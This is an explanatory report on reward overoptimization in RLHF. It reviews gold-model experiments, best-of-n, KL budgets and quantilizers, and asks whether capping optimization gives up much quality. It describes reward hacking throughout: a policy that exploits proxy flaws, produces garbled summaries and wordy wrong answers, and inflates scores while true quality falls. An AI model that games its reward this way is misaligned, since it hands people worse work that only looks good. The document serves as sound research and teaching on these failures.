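# What reward overoptimization curves show about the cost of capping optimization

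## Optimization caps and the argument that they cost little

AI developers can seldom measure directly what they want a system to do, so they optimize the system for a score that roughly tracks what they want. The system improves up to a point, after which the score can keep rising while the system gets worse. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. An optimization cap stops the process early by limiting how far optimizing for the score may move the system from its original behavior.

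A cap on optimization seems to give up some of what full optimization would have found. Some people infer that this loss is small because true quality rises and then falls as optimization increases. If true quality peaks early, a system that stops optimizing near the peak loses almost nothing. Stating this inference exactly requires a few technical terms, most of them from the training of language models.

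### Reward models and why they are only proxies

Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of chat assistants learn one from people's choices. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. From many thousands of such choices a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the network until the gap between two answers' numbers matches how reliably people choose one over the other, usually through the logistic formula

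$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When two options have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either, and when one leads by a point, people choose it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so researchers can shift them all to make the unoptimized system average zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first study to measure the effect of optimizing such scores in detail, does this.

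The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which the optimizer raises in place of a quality that the score only partly captures. The model is trained on a finite set of comparisons and learns whatever distinguished the preferred answers in them. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will score longer answers higher even at lengths where extra words no longer help. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, adds the examples of wordy, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare word fragments that happen to score well. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the system does get better at raising the score, even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

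People's choices also don't always match what they want, because labellers sometimes prefer work that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

To study the damage, researchers need a measure of true quality, and human judgement is too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization. Gao and colleagues therefore use a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. Its score is the gold reward, which counts as true quality within the experiment. The proxy reward comes from smaller reward models trained on the large model's choices, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices.

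### Two ways to optimize

A policy is the probability distribution over outputs that a system samples from. For a language model, it determines how likely each possible answer to a prompt is. The base policy is the policy before optimization starts. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it is a GPT-3 model that had already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples written by people.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the base policy unchanged. For each prompt, it draws n answers from that policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimization, and n = 1 is just the base policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely, then repeats the process with the adjusted model. Because each step builds on the one before, reinforcement learning can arrive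 at answers that the base policy would practically never have given.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the danger concrete. A prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Chance under the base policy | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

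The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the hack has a lot of. The proxy looks reliable under the base policy because it ranks the good answer above the fair one and the policy rarely produces the hack.

A single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. With best-of-n, two draws raise the average to 0.81 and four raise it to 0.84, because the good answer outscores the fair one. With more draws, the average falls to 0.81 at ten and 0.47 at a hundred, because the hack is more likely to appear and is always selected when it does. A hundred draws include it at least once 87% of the time. The peak, the amount of optimization at which true quality is highest, is at n = 4. Beyond the peak is overoptimization, the range in which proxy reward rises while gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models.

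### KL divergence and KL budgets

The number of draws says nothing about a system that has gone through reinforcement learning. For that, researchers usually report the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimized policy π and the base policy π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To calculate the divergence, we divide each output y's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average the results using the new policy's probabilities as weights. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical.

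Grouping the good and fair answers together leaves two outcomes in the example, the hack at 2% and everything else at 98%. If optimization raises the hack to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98) = 1.61 − 0.34 = 1.27 nats. Raising an outcome by the same 48 points from 50% to 98% takes only 0.60 nats. Making a rare output common therefore takes more divergence than the same increase in an output that is already common, and a proxy's mistakes are most likely to have gone unnoticed in rare outputs.

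For best-of-n, the divergence from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n when ties between outputs are negligible. This is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and about 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Gao and colleagues' largest run, with n = 60,000, reached about 10.

A KL budget is an upper limit on this divergence. A developer can enforce one by halting training when the divergence reaches the limit. The commoner practice is to subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward, which sets the budget indirectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the trade as a choice of the policy that maximizes

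$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

They interpret λ as optimization pressure. When λ is near zero, the system stays close to the base policy. As λ grows, the penalty matters less, and the system approaches an unrestrained maximizer of the proxy.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cap based on ranks. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top outputs that make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.5, the example above keeps the hack's 2% and 48 of the good answer's 49 percentage points. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the hack has 4% and the good answer 96%, for an average acceptability of 0.88. With q = 0.02, only the hack is left, and the average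 is 0.4.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilization as lying between imitation and optimization. A quantilizer with q = 1 reproduces the base policy, and it becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero. For any q in between, no output can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy.

Taylor was concerned with goals that leave something out. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it crashes the market in the process. Suppose the base distribution weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. Crashing the market is then rare, so a quantilizer will seldom pick it, however much money it would make. The hope, as Carey's post *When to use quantilization* describes it, is that people who write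 down a goal may forget some possible failures but should remember the ones they often commit themselves. Ordinary human actions should therefore do little hidden harm.

Taylor restated the idea in a later post, *Another view of quantilizers*, which treats the written goal as an estimate of the true one. The estimate is accurate on average over the base distribution but may be far off on any action that is rare under it. A plain maximizer selects for those rare actions, while a quantilizer optimizes as if the errors were as bad as possible. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, part of the appeal is that a designer can regard a whole class of actions as safe without trusting any single action in it.

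Nobody claimed that this safety had no downside. Agents that settle for good strategies seem less likely to find extraordinary ones, and MIRI expected the approach to reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable systems.

### The argument in five premises

Some published work makes claims similar to the claim that capping optimization loses little benefit. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. If a designer can convey only a little information about what is wanted, and some of the policies that look equally good beforehand are in fact better than others, then there is a proxy and a positive optimization pressure at which the system does better than any policy chosen in ignorance. They conclude that constraining capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. The post *Best of n with misaligned reward models for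 math reasoning* reports experiments in which the correctness of the selected answers often rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. It advises anyone with a bad reward model to "optimize a bit, but not too hard".

Neither work argues that the cap forgoes little, and Marklund and colleagues warn that constraints also limit the value a system can produce. The argument in full is therefore a reconstruction:

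1. With realistic proxies, true quality peaks at a modest amount of optimization.
2. An optimizer without a cap goes past the peak.
3. A developer can set a cap near the peak without seeing true quality.
4. The peak stays at modest optimization as proxies improve.
5. The quality that researchers measure is the quality that matters.

Conclusion: mild optimization forgoes little.

The cost of a cap is the gold reward that a system gives up because of the cap, relative to a stated alternative, so whether the cost is small depends on the alternative. In the three-answer example, a cap at two draws gives up 0.04 relative to best-of-4 but gains 0.34 relative to best-of-100.

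Premise 1 is limited to realistic proxies because error in a proxy does not by itself produce a peak in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is off by the same constant for every output. It ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n never makes quality fall. If true quality kept rising with realistic proxies, every cap would prevent real gains, and a tighter cap would prevent more.

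The argument that a cap sacrifices little depends on the claim that uncapped optimizers overshoot the peak, because it compares the capped system with one that has already lost part of its gains. If uncapped optimizers instead ran out of time or computing power before the peak, a cap would either have no effect or prevent some genuine improvement.

Premise 3 concerns what a developer can observe. During training, a developer can measure the proxy reward and the KL divergence at any moment, but not the gold reward. A developer could collect fresh human ratings throughout and stop when they decline, which is simple but expensive, as *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* notes. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that optimization therefore needs a principled limit. They argue that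 caps improve safety but don't address how much performance caps sacrifice. If developers cannot find the peak without measuring true quality, they will have to guess where to set caps, losing gains when they guess too low and protection when they guess too high.

Developers also keep improving their reward models with more comparisons and larger networks, and premise 4 extends the conclusion from today's proxies to later ones. If the peak moved outward as proxies improved, a fixed cap that sacrificed little performance at first would sacrifice more with each better reward model.

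The gold reward in these experiments is an average, and it often comes from another model. If it fails to capture what people care about, it may peak far from the point where real benefit ends or real harm begins. In that case, a small loss of gold reward would not show that the cap sacrificed little real benefit.

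## The measured rise and fall of true quality

The evidence for premise 1 begins with the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. Several later studies repeated their design or fitted their formulas to new data, and others found curves with a different shape.

### An experiment with a known true score

The gold model scored both answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion.

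The researchers then optimized the policy against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. In most PPO runs, they set the KL divergence penalty to zero, so nothing explicitly kept the policy near its starting point. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

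Single prompts are messier. The researchers print the answers that best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
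| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer has the highest proxy score at n = 10, but at larger n, worse answers score higher. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. The curves therefore measure how far optimization against a small proxy model departs from the large gold model's scores, which are sometimes wrong too.

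### The two fitted laws

Gold reward turned out to follow a simple formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The formula differs between the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. Roughly, α determines how steeply gold reward rises, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

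Under the best-of-n law, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the fall can take many draws. If the peak came at n = 19, or 2 nats, gold reward would return to the base policy's level at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100 draws. Under the reinforcement learning law, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the base policy's level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

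Gold reward would rise ever more slowly even if the proxy were perfect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

This limit holds however much information the policy has about which answers are good. A developer has to allow four times the divergence to double it. A curve that flattens early is therefore not enough to show that the proxy has become misleading. Only a fall in true quality, or a rise slower than this limit allows, indicates a problem with the proxy.

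Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new gold rewards well. This is stronger evidence for the law than a good fit alone, because a hump-shaped formula with two free constants will fit many hump-shaped curves.

The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. The researchers chose its form after seeing the data, and only then checked that a fit to the early part of each curve predicted the later part. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the base policy. Versions without that flaw extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself.

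Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect the larger policy to be better at finding a proxy's mistakes and so to peak sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both policies. Results were similar with a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

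This result supports the argument that caps sacrifice little. If the peak's location depends on the proxy and hardly at all on the policy, a developer could keep the same KL budget when moving to a larger policy, and would have less improvement to lose. But two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for systems that can.

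### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

It is easy to see why an imperfect proxy would waste effort. It is harder to see why it would make things worse, and the most obvious kind of error doesn't. Suppose the proxy reward X̂ is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Among answers with proxy reward x̂, the average gold reward is

$$E[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = E[X] + (\hat{x} - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

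If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is one quarter. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy is then 1 point better in gold reward on average, and an answer 8 points above is 2 points better. Three quarters of the apparent gain is noise, but gold reward still rises with proxy reward on average. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

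Noise of the assumed form cannot by itself explain why gold reward fell in the experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy on outputs unlike those it was trained on, as with the proxy that overvalues long answers. In their reading, noise makes gold reward climb less steeply than proxy reward, which lowers α, and extremal failures account for most of β. They inferred this by elimination and did not test it directly. They leave open the possibility that the noise does not have the assumed form.

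For best-of-n, there is an exact condition for a fall. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank a policy's answers to a prompt by proxy reward. They write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers that outscore a fraction u of the others. The expected quality of the answer that best-of-n selects is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor n u^(n−1) puts more weight on the highest ranks as n grows. With n = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% almost half the time. If Q never decreases, V never decreases either. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V can have at most one peak.

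In the earlier example with three possible answers, Q is 0.6 for the lowest 49% of the ranking (the fair answer), 0.9 for the next 49% (the good one) and 0.4 for the top 2% (the hack). The low quality at the top would barely lower the average over the whole ranking.

Normal noise can also produce such a defect if it is not independent of quality. If a reward model scores good answers consistently and bad answers erratically, the highest scores will mostly belong to bad answers overrated by chance. In simulations with such noise, Gui and colleagues found clear falls in four of six settings, and in the worst one best-of-n did worse than random choice. One proxy that failed this way still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. Independent errors can also cause a fall, but only if they are heavy-tailed.

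Two explanations fit the fall in true quality in the gold-model experiments. The outputs may be unlike the training data, or the scores may vary most for bad answers. In both cases, the problem occurs among the few highest-scoring answers.

### The same shape with human judges and other methods

Human judges had produced the same rise and fall two years earlier, which suggests that the shape is not just a quirk of using one model to judge another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used PPO to optimize a range of policies against one early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse. Among the most heavily optimized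 policies, labellers tended to prefer the summaries less as the reward model's predicted preference rose.

The paper's printed samples from an overoptimized policy are barely English. The summary of a post complaining that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends in "pls halp". The other printed samples end in similar pleas. The team found a related flaw in a later reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of a good summary, the model scored the longer version higher about two times in three. The posts in this test came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice.

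This policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two final policies the team recommended. Labellers preferred summaries from the 18-nat policy, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. So a policy can move well over 10 nats from its base and still be much better than it, at least with a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons.

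The team also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, using both their reward models and ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. When ROUGE was used to select summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. The task, base policy and method were the same, so the earlier peak came from using a cruder proxy.

Lambert describes a related 2022 experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues split human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped raising the score on the second. Two models trained on the same kind of data are likely to share some errors, so this check may well detect overoptimization late.

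Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly to make the preferred answer in each comparison more likely, relative to the base policy, than the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 judge the results. The models' win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With loose budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

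The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, and it has the same form as the best-of-n law. The results therefore support the square-root scale and a rise followed by a fall, but they don't distinguish between the two laws.

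Model size mattered more here than in the gold-model experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no fall. This is probably because the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues also show how such training can lead a model to give answers that are absent from its data. Suppose the data contain one comparison in which answer A is preferred to answer B, another in which B is preferred to A, and none that include a third answer, C. DPO's training objective then gives the same score to a policy that always answers C as to one that splits its answers evenly between A and B.

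In mathematics, researchers can check the selected answers against known solutions, so they need no judge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on difficult reasoning tasks from the BigBench-Hard collection.

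In one of the paper's examples, a wordy step-by-step solution with a wrong answer ranked first among 1,000 candidates. For another problem, a short correct solution ranked 976th. The paper proposes a selection method that penalizes unfamiliar answers, which removes most of the fall in true quality.

The main reward model in these tests dates from 2023. The GSM8K tests also used two small reward models from 2025, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and accuracy rose and then fell with those too. The results show that correctness can fall just as gold reward does, but the proxies were weak by 2026 standards.

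### Curves that keep rising and curves that only fall

Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. If this means that quality always falls eventually, no finite experiment can refute it. If it means that quality falls at the amounts of optimization developers use, several recent results contradict it. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in 2025 allows for four shapes when a system selects among samples: quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

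In the broadest test, most curves did not fall. Gui and colleagues applied 13 learned reward models to public collections of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Only one of the 65 resulting curves clearly rose and then fell. It came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model on programming problems, where the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32.

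Three other reward models, also on programming problems, made selection worse from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of the three has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the losses. The other 61 combinations showed no clear decline up to n = 32.

The same team generated 256 answers per problem for GSM8K and MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically clear fall. When the researchers withheld the question, one reward model's curve did fall, with accuracy on MATH-500 peaking at n = 4 and dropping 6 points by n = 256. The fall disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unfamiliar input format may have hurt accuracy more than the missing information did. This is consistent with the extremal account, since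 the reward model failed on input unlike what it had been trained to score.

The two sets of results on GSM8K conflict, but Yu and colleagues used a smaller model to write the answers, weaker reward models and twice as many draws. The reward models seem the most likely cause. Both teams used models from the Skywork family. Accuracy rose and then fell when the reward model had about 0.6 or 1 billion parameters. With the 4-billion-parameter version, accuracy showed no clear fall on GSM8K and was still at its highest on MATH-500 at n = 256. Running both sets of reward models on the same answers would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

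*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) offers similar evidence, using evaluators that reason through a problem before scoring a response. With more compute spent on evaluation, quality kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew from one to eight. The paper argues that extra samples help less with weaker evaluators, because noise or bias leads them to overvalue some responses. However, eight responses amount to only 1.2 nats, a range in which many weaker proxies would also still improve quality.

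At the other extreme, optimization can do harm without first producing any gain. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small reinforcement learning study of legal reasoning. Accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% after 15 of the full run's 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. During training, the proxy reward had almost no correlation with correctness. For a system like this, the best KL budget is close to zero, and a cap set at a level that worked elsewhere would allow most of the damage.

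These cases limit how broadly premise 1 applies. With learned reward models, true quality often peaks at modest optimization, especially when the proxy is small or the task is unlike the proxy's training data. With stronger proxies, there is often no peak within the range researchers test, and with bad ones there is none because quality falls immediately.

A rising curve does not rule out a later fall. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until the number of draws, n, approaches 1/δ, so a flaw in the top 0.1% would barely show with 32 draws. The KL divergence is 2.5 nats at 32 draws and about 4.5 at 256, while the gold-model experiments went to 10 nats.

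A distant peak matters little, though, to a developer who can draw only 32 samples per prompt. If true quality starts to fall at n = 1,000, that developer will never reach the decline, and a cap at 8 only gives up the gains from drawing more.

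## How KL budgets, best-of-n and quantilizers limit optimization

Most measured curves come from best-of-n or reinforcement learning and plot quality against the number of draws or the KL divergence, so they may not apply to a developer who uses a different cap. Best-of-n and quantilizers both select outputs by their rank on the proxy, so a researcher can use data from one to work out the curve for the other. But a KL budget limits only the total divergence, and two policies with the same total can differ greatly in quality and risk.

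### Selection by rank

Give each output a rank u, the fraction of the base policy's outputs that it outscores on the proxy. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the base probability of an output at rank u by n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier under the new policy:

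$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that the second integral equals −1/n.

A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output it keeps by 1/q and drops the rest. This multiplier is the same for every output it can produce, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/q).

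| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of a quantilizer with q = 1/n (nats) | q at which a quantilizer matches the KL of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 0.0045% |

The formula for best-of-n assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base policy. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. In the earlier example with a good, a fair and a hack answer, best-of-4 is 0.47 nats from the base policy, not 0.64. The formula is accurate for long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice. For a prompt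 like "What is the capital of France?", it is well above the true value by the time n reaches about 20. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a similar bound under weaker assumptions. Published curves that use the formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-n is from the base policy, but cannot understate it.

Best-of-n averages Q(u), the true quality at each rank, with the weights n u^(n−1). A quantilizer takes a plain average of Q over the top ranks:

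$$V(q) = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} Q(u)\,du$$

A researcher who has many outputs per prompt, each with a proxy score and a gold score, can calculate both the best-of-n and quantilizer curves from the same data. Best-of-n gives more weight to outputs with a higher proxy rank, and any weighting that rises with rank is a mixture of quantilizers. Best-of-n is therefore equivalent to a quantilizer that picks a new q at random each time, with an average of 2/(n + 1).

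Each point on the best-of-n curve is therefore a weighted average of points on the quantilizer curve, so the best-of-n peak can't be higher than the quantilizer peak. In the three-answer example, best-of-n peaks at an average acceptability of 0.84, while a quantilizer with q = 0.51 reaches 0.88. Evidence that best-of-n improves quality is also evidence that some quantilizer improves it at least as much.

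### Limits on single outputs

Best-of-n can select an output only if it appears among the n draws. If the output has probability p under the base policy, the chance that it appears is at most np. Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy, and a quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely. These limits are called pointwise bounds because they hold for each output separately.

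A pointwise bound also limits harm. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, with zero for harmless outputs. Multiplying each output's probability by its harm and adding up gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; n\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y)$$

for best-of-n, and the same with 1/q in place of n for a quantilizer. MIRI states the result for quantilizers as a limit of 10 times the base policy's expected cost when q = 0.1, and 100 times when q = 0.01. Nobody has to know what the harm is for this to hold. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 selects the hack 7.8% of the time, just under the limit of four times 2%. The bound is nearly tight here because the proxy ranks the hack first.

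These guarantees depend on how safe the base policy is. If one in a million of its answers does serious harm, that share could rise to 0.1% with best-of-1,000 and 6% with best-of-60,000.

The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers can go wrong in repeated games, partly for this reason. A system that makes k best-of-n choices in a row can make a particular sequence of choices up to nᵏ times more likely. Beirami and colleagues discuss applying best-of-n to successive blocks of an answer, which generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many draws. With ten blocks and four draws for each, the divergence is at most 6.4 nats, about the same as for best-of-1,600 on whole answers. But a particular answer could become up to about a million times more likely, compared with at most 1,600 times for best-of-1,600.

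A KL budget sets no fixed limit on how many times more likely a policy can make an output. Suppose a very harmful output has a base probability of one in a million. Within a budget of 1 nat, a policy can produce it 9.5% of the time, which is 95,000 times as often. If the base probability is one in a billion, the policy can still produce it 5.9% of the time. Best-of-6, which also uses about 1 nat, could produce the one-in-a-million output at most six times in a million. KL divergence averages the logarithms of these multiples over the policy's outputs, so a huge multiple on a small share of outputs adds little to it.

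Whether an optimizer uses its budget this way depends on the proxy. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy reward and λ the optimization pressure. A ceiling on the scores therefore limits this factor, but if the proxy can give a rare output an enormous score, the factor can be enormous too. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), KL budgets can fail badly when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, while best-of-n avoids the most severe failures for a broad class of such rewards.

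### Comparing the caps on normal scores

Which cap gives up more proxy reward depends on what the developer holds fixed. The table compares four ways of selecting outputs from the base policy, assuming its proxy scores are normally distributed. Gains are in standard deviations above the base policy's average score.

| Cap | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Most that any output's probability can grow |
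|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 10 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.30 | 10 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 4.1 times |
| Best possible policy for its KL | 1.67 | 1.40 | no limit |

The quantilizer gains more than best-of-n at the same pointwise bound, but at the same KL divergence it gains less and has a tighter pointwise bound. The policy that gains the most for its KL has no pointwise bound. A developer who worries about rare disasters would therefore rank the caps differently from one who worries about general drift from the base policy.

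At least in principle, a quantilizer uses computing more efficiently than best-of-n. A developer can build a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing outputs until one scores above the threshold for the top 10%, which takes ten draws on average. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat, and conclude that it raises reward more than best-of-n for a given amount of computing, while best-of-n offers a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. To use rewind-and-repeat, the developer has to know the threshold, which varies from prompt to prompt.

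The quantilizer has this advantage at a fixed pointwise bound for any distribution of scores, not just normal ones. Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy reward of any policy whose expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever the harm may be. If a policy made some output more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, a harm caused only by that output would exceed the limit, so every acceptable policy must respect the pointwise bound. The highest-scoring policy within that bound gives the top-ranked outputs the maximum probability it allows until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

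Turning this into a guarantee about true reward requires an assumption about what the proxy leaves out. Carey writes true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy. If the hidden part is also never positive, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. If the developer chooses q well, no other policy can guarantee a higher expected true reward across all hidden parts that meet these conditions.

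The guarantee weakens if ordinary behaviour does good that the proxy doesn't count. Suppose this uncounted value is +1 for 90% of the base policy's outputs and −9 for the other 10%. The average is zero, so the base policy looks harmless. But if the proxy ranks the bad 10% highest, a 0.1-quantilizer selects only those outputs, and its average uncounted value is −9. Carey shows that when uncounted losses have a limit but uncounted gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation. When neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

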